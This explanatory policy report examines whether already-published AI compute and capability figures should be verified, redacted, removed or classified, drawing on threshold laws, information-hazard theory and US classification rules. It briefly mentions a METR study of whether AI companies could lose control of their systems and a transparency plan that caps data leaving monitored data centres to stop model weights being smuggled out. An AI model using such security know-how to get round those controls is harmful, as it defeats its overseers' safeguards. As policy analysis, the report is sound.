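# Whether governments or developers should review AI compute and capability figures that are already public

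## Which AI figures are public, and what a review could do to them

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, governments and independent researchers regularly publish figures on AI compute and capability. Compute figures measure the computing power behind a system, such as how many chips a company has, how much electricity its data centres draw, and how much arithmetic went into training a model. Capability figures describe what a model can do. Legislators use these figures to decide which models a law should cover, and researchers use them to work out how fast the technology is moving.

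The main question is whether a government or developer should check these figures after publication, redact parts of them, or declare them secret. It is easy to confuse with the questions of whether to withhold new figures and whether to correct wrong ones. A government that withdraws a published figure is trying to recover information that other people already have, a problem that a developer avoids by never releasing the figure. The government also wants the change to go unnoticed, unlike someone correcting an error, who wants people to see it.

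### Compute figures

"Compute" is short for computing power, and it refers to both the hardware and the work the hardware does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the compute used for a task to the distance a car travels. In this comparison, the chip's rate of work corresponds to the car's speed. The amount of compute used is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The rate of work is measured in FLOP per second. Training compute is the total number of operations a developer used to train a model. These totals run to figures like 10^25, a one followed by twenty-five zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as many operations.

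A chip count gives the number of processors that somebody has installed, bought, or received permission to buy, and these numbers can differ widely. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released export-licensing records. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the records showed that the United States Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers as of 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The 880,000 figure counts permissions. None of those chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said that it had halted shipments to China of the H200, the Nvidia chip at the centre of the dispute.

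Data-centre power, which analysts state in megawatts, limits how many chips a site can run and is hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists detectability among the features that make compute attractive to policymakers, because large-scale AI work often needs thousands of specialised chips in one large building that uses a lot of electricity.

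Some round, invented numbers show how the three measures connect. Suppose each chip, with its share of the networking and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts. A 150-megawatt site can then power 100,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the training software keeps it usefully busy 40% of the time, the site performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It reaches 10^25 operations in about three days, 10^26 in about 29 days, and about 3.5 × 10^26 in 100 days. Anyone who knows the power supply and the length of the run can therefore roughly estimate the training compute, and analysts do so where developers publish nothing.

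People want these totals because, according to Sastry and colleagues, general performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute. But a compute figure is only loose, indirect evidence of capability. They also describe specialised systems that do impressive work with far less compute than the largest models, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that better algorithms could sharply reduce the amount an advanced model needs.

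### Capability figures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score models, and the most common capability figure is the share of tasks that a model gets right. The score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and prompts during the test. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so a published percentage is incomplete without a description of the harness, even if it is accurate.

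A time horizon is meant to express a model's test results in units that an outsider can picture. Evaluators time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against the human working time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a stated success rate, often 50%. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take minutes or many hours. The same model's horizon at 80% will be shorter, and a reader given only the task length cannot tell which rate was used. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is the best-known publisher of these figures.

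Composite indices combine many benchmarks into one scale, because a single benchmark no longer separates the leading models once they all score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes such an index. Usually, a statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability jointly from all the scores. Correcting or withdrawing a single benchmark score in a review therefore also changes the index values that depend on it, including those for models that nobody meant to review.

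The two families also differ in how far an outsider can check them. A training run happens once, inside one company, and the exact count of operations is recorded in that company's logs. Anyone with access to the model and the tasks can reproduce a benchmark score. Withdrawing a score does little while the model is still on sale, because outsiders can run the test again.

### Who publishes them

Developers publish figures in announcements, in model cards (the documents that accompany a release) and in reports required by statute. A regulator with the right powers can examine the evidence behind these figures. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to request technical documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI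 Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one group of requests concerned safety and security, and another went to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not list training compute among the subjects, but the power to demand documents and, if the answers fall short, test the model directly would seem well suited to checking a doubtful capability claim.

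Governments publish licensing records, test results and lists of regulated models. A government reviewing these has the originals and can compare the published versions with them. But a government rarely publishes as a single body. The Commerce Department decided on the chip licences, but a member of Congress made the records public, so an official who wanted to withdraw them would have had to deal with another branch of government.

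The remaining group consists of independent estimators: university researchers, nonprofits and journalists. They work from open material such as chip sales, building permits and the developers' own statements. The European requests go to model providers, and the California statute discussed below binds developers, so neither applies to a researcher who estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by the days they ran. The practical way to review an estimate is to ask for the calculation and redo it. A developer could settle the matter by publishing the true number, but that would disclose the information it had withheld.

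### What a review can do

A reviewer has six choices. The table compares them using the chip-licence records of 19 November, as seen by someone who saved a copy that day. Everything in the middle column is hypothetical.

| Choice | What the authority or publisher would do | What the reader with a copy has |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | The Commerce Department compares the total with its licence files and announces the result | The same number, with more or less reason to trust it |
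| Correct | The committee issues a new total and explains the error | An outdated copy, and a notice to that effect |
| Redact | The committee posts a new version with Tencent and Alibaba blacked out | Both names, plus a sign of what the reviewer finds sensitive |
| Remove from a website | The committee takes the file down | The whole file |
| Classify | An authority with the legal power declares the records secret | The same words on the page, and a new uncertainty about the legal position |
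| Leave alone | Nobody acts | A number that slowly goes out of date |

A reader who compares the redacted version with the original can see which lines the government worries about. Redaction also takes some skill. If the reviewer hid Tencent's 150,000 but left the total and every other buyer's figure in place, even a reader who had never seen the original could recover the number by subtraction.

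Removing or classifying the figures most affects people who look for them later. Someone who looks for the records in a year may find a dead link and have to rely on news reports, while the people who had the strongest interest in the numbers in November, including Chinese chip buyers, will probably have saved them. Classification also adds legal duties for those who hold the information, but whether those duties can apply to a member of the public who obtained a copy honestly is a separate question.

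Verification is less simple than it appears in the table. An official could confirm that the licences add up to nearly 880,000, and many readers would still mistake that number for chips delivered. A review might be useful here for adding a sentence next to the figure that explains the difference.

### Why laws depend on compute figures

A legislature that wants to regulate only the most powerful AI models needs a way to identify them. A training compute figure is available before a model exists, whereas capability, the more natural test, can be measured only afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues argue that compute tracks performance reasonably well, that a developer can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards, and that a high threshold spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford runs of that size. They think a threshold should serve as a filter that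 triggers closer scrutiny, not as a measure of danger, and that it needs a mechanism for updates. They add that courts could use compute even where no statute mentions it, for instance as a sign that a developer should have foreseen some harm.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text current to 27 July 2026, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk, the category with the heaviest duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the models in the category, subject to trade secrets, and may itself designate a model that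 it becomes aware of but hasn't been notified about. Article 52 doesn't specify how the Commission becomes aware, and a published outside estimate is one obvious way. An estimate that no statute requires can therefore lead to a legal duty for the company whose model it describes.

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The threshold may no longer pick out the right models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change the number by delegated act, without a new law.

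In the United States the usual threshold is 10^26 operations, and its legal status has been less stable. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used it first, to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A California bill with the same threshold, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

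New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In amending the act, the legislature partly replaced its reliance on compute with a test based on revenue, which accountants already audit. A "large" developer is now defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

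At the federal level there is only a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 and which also sets a threshold of 10^26. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a Commerce Department official could raise the threshold but not lower it, and would have to review it at least every two years and publish the reasons. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive it. The administration has tried to override state AI laws by executive order and similar means, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) stresses that none of these is a statute. As of early December 2026, only the European and Californian thresholds have legal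 force.

California's SB 53 uses training compute to determine who must publish a transparency report, but doesn't require the report to disclose that compute. The required contents include the release date, languages and intended uses, and the largest developers must also summarize their risk assessments. The omission already affects public understanding. Brookings, the Washington research institute, states in an explainer of the law that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above the current generation. That is hard to reconcile with Bertuzzi's figure of tens of models about to pass 10^25, a threshold only ten times lower. Brookings is probably wrong, but without published totals a reader has little to check either claim against. The legislature seems to have anticipated this difficulty. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the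 state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who falls under them.

### Two opposed worries

One worry is that published figures help competitors and criminals. A rival who learns how much compute went into a successful model learns roughly what it would cost to match. A thief or saboteur who learns where the chips are knows which building to study, and a criminal who sees a model's high score on a hacking test learns that it is worth misusing. Sastry and colleagues list the leakage of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing AI through compute. California's legislators accepted a version of this concern in SB 53, which lets developers redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

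The opposite worry is that without the figures, nobody outside the companies can tell what is happening. The first policy mechanism Sastry and colleagues describe is using public information about compute to estimate what different actors can do, now and in future, which fails if the information is no longer public. In the findings that open SB 53, the legislature complains that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

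The balance between the two worries depends a good deal on who already knew the number. With the chip licences, Tencent, Nvidia and the Commerce Department presumably knew what Tencent had applied for. The people who learned most on 19 November were Tencent's competitors and the American public, including members of Congress who were then arguing over new limits on chip exports for the annual defence bill. But the developer may be the only party that knows the exact training compute of an unreleased model, and a foreign laboratory would learn as much from that number as any legislator.

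## Arguments about withholding a figure that is already known

Philosophers and AI researchers have written a good deal about dangerous information, mostly for people deciding whether to publish it. Some of their reasons for restraint no longer apply once a figure is public. Others still apply, and a few become reasons to leave the figure alone.

### How a true figure can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. This definition excludes a wrong compute total, for which the remedy is a correction. Bostrom sorts hazards partly by what is passed on. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out alone, and sometimes learning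 that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public.

In Bostrom's terms, a data centre's address is data, while a high score on a hacking test is more like an idea because it shows what is possible. Either can become an attention hazard when an official singles it out. Bostrom argues that an adversary must search a huge number of possible ways to do harm for the best one, so anyone who narrows the search helps the adversary. He calls it a mistake to assume that discussing something already public can do no further harm.

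That gives late review a basis in theory, but Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogues the hazards but doesn't estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

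In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. How much it helps an attacker depends largely on "counterfactual possession", meaning whether he would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from other attackers. It also depends on whether he can use the knowledge. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

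Publishing a flaw helps defenders only if a fix exists and they can spread it easily. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch out automatically, so publishing the flaw tends to help. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

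Their conclusion applies only weakly to compute and capability figures. A rival who reads a training total still needs the chips, the data and the engineers, whereas someone who downloads a trained model can start using it. A model's high hacking score also gives a bank a reason to fix its own security flaws sooner. And they deliberately leave benefits other than security out of their framework, including public oversight, which is the main reason legislators want compute totals.

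Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that some other group would soon have published the same thing. They argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The same test is useful for removals. Few people may notice if a ministry removes one page, but if it removes sensitive pages as a matter of policy, interested readers will learn to save everything on the first day.

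Competition can also cause harm, even when no criminal is involved. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good, but thinks openness about source code, science and "possibly capability" could tighten the race to build advanced AI. Suppose a system needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would probably lose first place to somebody less careful by doing it. A published score could help tighten the race by showing the runner-up how close it is. Withdrawing the score later wouldn't help much, because the runner-up is among the readers most certain to have seen it.

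### One publisher is enough

Even if almost everyone agrees that a figure should stay private, one person can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can go wrong even when everyone means well. Imagine several people who each hold the same figure. Each estimates whether publishing would do good, each estimate contains a random error, and each publishes if the answer comes out positive. If the chance that one person misjudges a harmful release is *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

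P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues consider a release whose true value is −1, where each holder estimates that value with an error that has a standard deviation of 1. A single holder then publishes by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one holder publishes is about 50% with four holders and 58% with five. Their historical example is the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it, arguing that secrecy kept nuclear policy away from public scrutiny.

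The reverse problem also arises when a project needs everyone's cooperation, because any one person can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him, which one giantess refused to do. Withdrawing a published figure is such a project, because every archive, newspaper and private website with a copy has to comply. To use invented numbers, if twenty holders each independently had a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them would comply is only 36%.

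The curse can affect reviewers too, though Bostrom and colleagues don't discuss this case. If any of five agencies can order a removal, the agency that most overestimates the danger decides for the other four. On the assumptions above, a removal that does more harm than good would go ahead 58% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The holders can share their reasoning before anyone acts. They can each require a higher estimated value before acting alone. In one version of the model, a person deciding alongside three others should publish only if the estimated value exceeds 1, instead of 0. Or they can defer to a vote or an institution. For late review, this would require several agencies to agree before one of them takes a figure down.

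One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most others with his clearance would presumably have voted against it. They admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, but answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past institutions may have discouraged dissent so heavily that a little excess dissent did good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a later reply, builds on their admission about history, though neither side has a count of cases.

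### What a late review could still achieve

The simplest argument for reviewing a figure that is already public is that few people may have noticed it. A saboteur can find a number on page 212 of a public planning document only if he knows the document exists. If the office removes the number early and quietly, he may never find it.

A low download count is only mildly reassuring, because someone planning an attack on a data centre searches planning documents more carefully than the public does. The office's server logs also won't show copies that people passed on or that automatic archives made. Removing a page can also show a careful searcher where to look, if they notice it is missing.

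Another argument for withholding is that a government or developer adds information when it confirms a public estimate. Suppose an outside analyst estimates that a model took 10^26 operations to train, but the true total could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. If the developer confirms the estimate, it removes that doubt, and a rival deciding whether to spend billions on a similar run might value the certainty highly. Bostrom's remark that a mere demonstration can help an imitator supports this argument.

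This is a good reason for officials to refuse to comment on widely read estimates, but it seldom justifies withdrawing a figure. Taking down a number the government has already confirmed doesn't restore doubt about its accuracy, and ordering the removal of an unconfirmed estimate comes close to confirming it. An agency could hide its motive by removing whole classes of documents on a fixed schedule, but this would also remove many harmless pages.

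According to the compilation argument, which lawyers call the mosaic theory, harmless facts can reveal something sensitive when a reader combines them. The legal scholar David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, describes it as a basic precept of intelligence gathering. For example, analysts can estimate training compute from a site's power supply and the length of the training run, neither of which reveals much alone.

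Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts this as a fact but observes that people usually put it forward as an argument in legal disputes, where it causes problems. Pozen thinks the theory is essentially valid but objects that American agencies have applied it in ways nobody can falsify. An official can claim that a seemingly harmless fact would reveal something sensitive when combined with others, then refuse to say what it would reveal because that is sensitive. Government lawyers have used the theory more often since September 2001 to resist requests for records, according to Just Security, a national security law site. Even the history of its use is hard to obtain. When a requester sought the FBI's own records about the theory, the bureau explained its handling of the request so poorly that a federal appeals court reversed a ruling in the bureau's favour (Justia's summary of *Shapiro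 v. Department of Justice*, 2019).

A reviewer could test the claim, at least for compute figures. Suppose outsiders know a site's power supply but know only that a training run there lasted between 30 and 150 days. Their estimate of the total compute is uncertain by a factor of five, and publishing the exact length would remove that uncertainty. If release dates and staff interviews already put the length between 90 and 110 days, withholding it protects very little. An agency could give this calculation to a judge or an inspector in confidence. It should also check whether somebody has already published the combined estimate, because removing one of the figures used to make it would then be too late.

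### A worked example

These considerations fit into a rough formula:

Net benefit of withdrawal = H × s − A − U

H is the total harm that dangerous readers would do with the figure, and s is the share of those readers who have no copy and wouldn't get one elsewhere. A is the harm caused by the attention that the removal draws, and U is the value of the uses that honest readers lose.

The numbers in the table are invented and are in millions of dollars. In one case, a city planning office has mistakenly posted a document showing how much power each hall of a data centre draws and where its backup supply is weakest. An employee notices after two days. In the other, a developer wants to withdraw a model's score on a hacking benchmark eight months after announcing it. By then, newspapers have quoted the score and banks use it to decide how quickly to update their software.

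| | Power document, two days old | Hacking score, eight months old |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if all dangerous readers have it (H) | 100 | 100 |
| Share who lack a copy (s) | 90% | 5% |
| Harm avoided (H × s) | 90 | 5 |
| Cost of attention (A) | 10 | 15 |
| Cost of lost use (U) | 5 | 20 |
| Net benefit | +75 | −30 |

The harm is the same in both columns, and the results differ mainly because different people already have each figure. Withdrawal breaks even when s equals (A + U) / H, which is 15% for the power document and 35% for the score.

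The planning office has to act quickly and avoid publicity. If the share of dangerous readers without a copy halves every week, it falls below 15% between the second and third weeks. If a local newspaper reports the removal and the harm from attention rises from 10 to 90, the net benefit drops from 75 to −5, even before counting the readers who then find an archived copy.

The formula also fails if a single attacker can do all the damage. Suppose ten people would use the document and one of them already has it. Keeping it from the other nine appears to prevent 90% of the harm, but if the person who has it acts, the data centre still loses power. The office would do better to repair the backup supply, which helps no matter who has the document. Changing a fact is often better than hiding it, though that isn't possible for a training total or a benchmark score.

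Nobody can measure H or s with much confidence, and the agency that wants a figure removed will usually be the one guessing their values. Audits of past government reviews, which a later section covers, give some evidence of how well officials make such judgments.

### Different details for different readers

A developer can share information with some people without making it public. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that researchers can release basic insights, detailed results, code or a finished tool, and that each helps a different group. Graded disclosure applies the same idea to audiences by giving the public a general statement and sharing the details with people the publisher trusts.

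At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised public transparency about their safety measures, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. In those cases they would share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, considers how this could apply before a training run begins. His list of information includes the expected compute in FLOP, the expected capability level, the dates of the run, and the location and size of the computing cluster. For example, a company could tell the public that its security meets its commitments, and tell its government which of five standard security levels it has reached.

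Belfield also argues that these figures can be checked against one another. Compute, duration, the size of the training data and expected capability should be roughly proportional, so a company that understated one of them would create a mismatch that a regulator could ask about. Redacting one figure therefore makes it harder to check the others.

Belfield takes seriously the worry that naming a cluster could invite a cyberattack, and would give the details only to governments if publishing them raised the risk. But he doubts that a cluster's location will stay secret for long. Satellite images can show gas turbines and power connections, and a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training a leading model, so an observer can guess its purpose. For most of the commercially sensitive items, including compute, he lists the costs and benefits of publication and leaves others to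 weigh them.

Grading the precision of a figure works best before its first release, because a publisher can add precision later but can't withdraw it. Someone who has read that a model took 3.5 × 10^26 operations will still know it after the developer changes the page to "above 10^26". The developer can still grade what it hasn't published, such as the logs behind the total or the figures for its next model. A regulator who sees the logs in confidence can confirm whether a public figure is right without publishing anything new.

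### Rivals who show each other their figures

Some proposals would disclose figures so that rivals can read them, which this section has so far counted as a harm. If two states agree to limit AI development, each needs to know that the other is keeping to the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft of such an agreement, led by the United States and China. The draft sets limits on training in FLOP and relies on verification because the two governments don't trust each other. A state that can't see its rival's figures may also overestimate them, as the United States overestimated Soviet missile numbers during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

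The most far-reaching version comes from *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, Plan A, under which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the world then pauses new training runs. Training later resumes under "total research transparency".

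The group's *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026) would require companies to train new models only in special data centres watched by American and Chinese monitors. Anyone could see the algorithms, code and experiments, and could buy computing time there to run their own tests. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, would stay locked inside, along with some data and settings. To stop anyone smuggling the weights out, the plan would cap all outgoing information at about one megabyte per second and record everything that left in a public database. At that rate, sending out a hypothetical two-terabyte model would take up the entire connection for about 23 days, and the transfer would appear in the database.

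The drawback of total transparency is that secret projects elsewhere could copy the algorithms. The group guesses, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak. Its guess is 47% under "filtered" transparency, where only approved reports, finished models and the researchers themselves leave the site, and 14% if researchers stayed inside and couldn't communicate out. Its members admit that they aren't security experts. If the guesses are roughly right, filtering would reduce leaks fairly modestly, and the group thinks bad regulation is the greater danger. If the evidence were public, governments would no longer depend on employees of the companies they regulate for technical advice.

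The group claims that companies would stop racing for better algorithms if competitors could copy each one immediately, whereas Bostrom warns that openness tightens the race. These views seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions. Bostrom assumes that any developer may press ahead, so a leader who shares everything loses the margin that would let it pause. In Plan A, the two governments enforce the pace, so no developer needs a lead in order to pause. If the agreement collapsed after the algorithms were out, the world would be in the position Bostrom feared, with more competitors close behind the leader.

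The group also concedes that a company might avoid research likely to embarrass it if it couldn't hide the results, and that the leading companies and much of the American government would probably oppose the plan.

In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR would welcome the idea but doubts that it will happen. She draws on her work on a METR report about whether AI companies could lose control of their systems. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, so it could not ask for a detailed account of the training process just to see what turned up. The companies could redact what they had shared, so for months only a tiny group inside METR could discuss all of it. When the group could talk to more people, it learned of considerations it had missed.

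Her experience is also relevant to the compilation argument. If a hostile reader can learn something unexpected by combining dull facts, so can a safety researcher, and a reviewer who removes a figure can't know which combinations he has prevented. Officials who use the compilation argument to justify a removal should also consider the research that may be lost.

Cotra doesn't think the plan is close to practical, because governments would have to force powerful companies to give up very valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She expects a narrower system that relies on outside auditors, and is most hopeful about placing them inside the companies. They could check a published compute total against the developer's records without releasing the records, but the public would have to trust their result.

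## What the law allows after information has become public

An auditor works inside a company by agreement, but a government needs a legal power to classify or remove a figure against its publisher's wishes. In the United States, most of those powers cover only information that the government made, paid for or controls. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons and materials.

A developer can delete a benchmark score from its own website unless a statute requires it to publish the score. It has much less control over other people's copies. Trade-secret protection ends when the owner publishes the secret. Copyright covers the wording of a report but not the facts in it, as the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about telephone listings. The developer could ask a website to take down a copied report but would have no claim against someone who typed the score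 into a spreadsheet.

### Ordinary classification

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information. The order was still in force on 17 August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, signed new appeal procedures under it (ISOO, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, 2026).

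Under the order, an official with classification authority may classify information only if it falls within a listed category and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The information must also belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. The order's definition of "information" includes this last requirement, which therefore applies to all its other rules.

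Suppose a private laboratory tests its new model on a hacking benchmark at its own expense and posts a score of 71%. The score could easily fit the order's listed categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security. But the government doesn't own the score, didn't commission it and doesn't control it, so the order gives nobody the power to classify it. An agency that received a copy could classify its own memo about what the score means for American networks, but that wouldn't restrict the score on the laboratory's web page.

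Whether a test result counts as information produced for the government depends on who ran the test and for whom. If the Defense Department had paid the laboratory for the evaluation, the result would qualify. So would a score from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit. Results from the classified process that Executive Order 14409 created for testing models' cyber abilities would also qualify (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

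The 2009 order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". This rule would protect a university's study of how models solve school mathematics problems. It probably wouldn't protect the laboratory's hacking score, because the score's connection to national security is fairly obvious and testing a commercial product may not count as basic research. The rule matters most to researchers with federal grants, whose results the government might otherwise claim as its own and classify.

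The law supports the compilation argument only in a limited form. An official may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that the separate items don't, and if that association or relationship meets the normal standards for secrecy. For example, a government analyst might match forty published hacking scores, including the 71%, to the software that runs the country's water utilities. An official could classify the chart if it showed which utilities a model could break into, but the forty scores would stay unclassified. If a journalist made the same chart, the classification order wouldn't cover it, because the government would neither have produced it nor control it.

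An agency can reclassify information that the government has declassified and released only if the agency head personally approves it in writing. The agency must first determine, document by document, that reclassification is necessary to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage" to national security. It must also be able to recover the information reasonably without drawing undue attention to it, and must promptly inform the National Security Advisor and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). If the document is in the National Archives and the public has been using it, the Archivist suspends access while the ISOO director decides whether to approve the reclassification.

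The recovery condition is probably impossible to meet for a figure on the internet. An agency might recover three paper copies by visiting three libraries, but it can't recover a web page that thousands of people have opened. Asking them to delete it would also draw attention to the figure.

This test doesn't apply to the laboratory's 71%, because the government never classified that figure. A score that CAISI had posted would be a harder case, because the reclassification rule covers information released "after declassification", and a score that was unclassified from the start was never declassified. An official might claim that the stricter conditions therefore don't apply, and classify the score for the first time. The official would still have to describe the damage from disclosure, which is difficult when the score is already public.

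Officials also may not use classification to hide an error, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. In principle, this prevents an agency from classifying its own test result because a favoured company did badly. Anyone who suspects such a motive can request a declassification review and then appeal to a panel of senior officials, but the process is slow. In August 2026, ISOO counted more than 1,200 pending appeals, more than half of which had reached the panel because an agency had missed a deadline.

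A president can change all of these limits without Congress. President Clinton's 1995 order banned reclassification after an authorised release. President George W. Bush allowed it in 2003, and the Obama administration continued to allow it but added conditions.

### The nuclear exception

Congress created a separate category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 Act that replaced it kept the category with a slightly changed definition. Restricted Data now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, explains that such information is "born classified", meaning that it belongs to the category from the moment somebody creates it, even if the government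 doesn't own it. A physicist who worked out a weapon design while working alone could not lawfully pass it to anyone without authorisation, and might not be allowed to keep it.

In practice, an official still has to notice privately generated information before the government can treat it as Restricted Data. Under regulations from 1998, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must personally make that decision in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

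For most of the category's history, the government asked for cooperation. In March 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s, four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges when the commission asked them to.

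Officials long read the Act to mean that they couldn't reclassify Restricted Data once they had declassified it. The 1998 regulations loosened this restriction slightly by letting the Energy Department classify newly generated information in a subject it had already declassified, if the information hadn't spread widely in public.

Congress also changed the rules for Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name and mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. In 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked for the power to move some of it back to Restricted Data, saying it contained sensitive design information that needed stronger protection (Federation of American Scientists, *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*). *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* (Aftergood 2012) reported that Congress was about to agree, and it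 did so in the defence authorization act that became law in January 2013. Aftergood expected the immediate effect on the public to be negligible, because the public couldn't see either category. The amendment is therefore a poor precedent for taking back a figure that people have already read.

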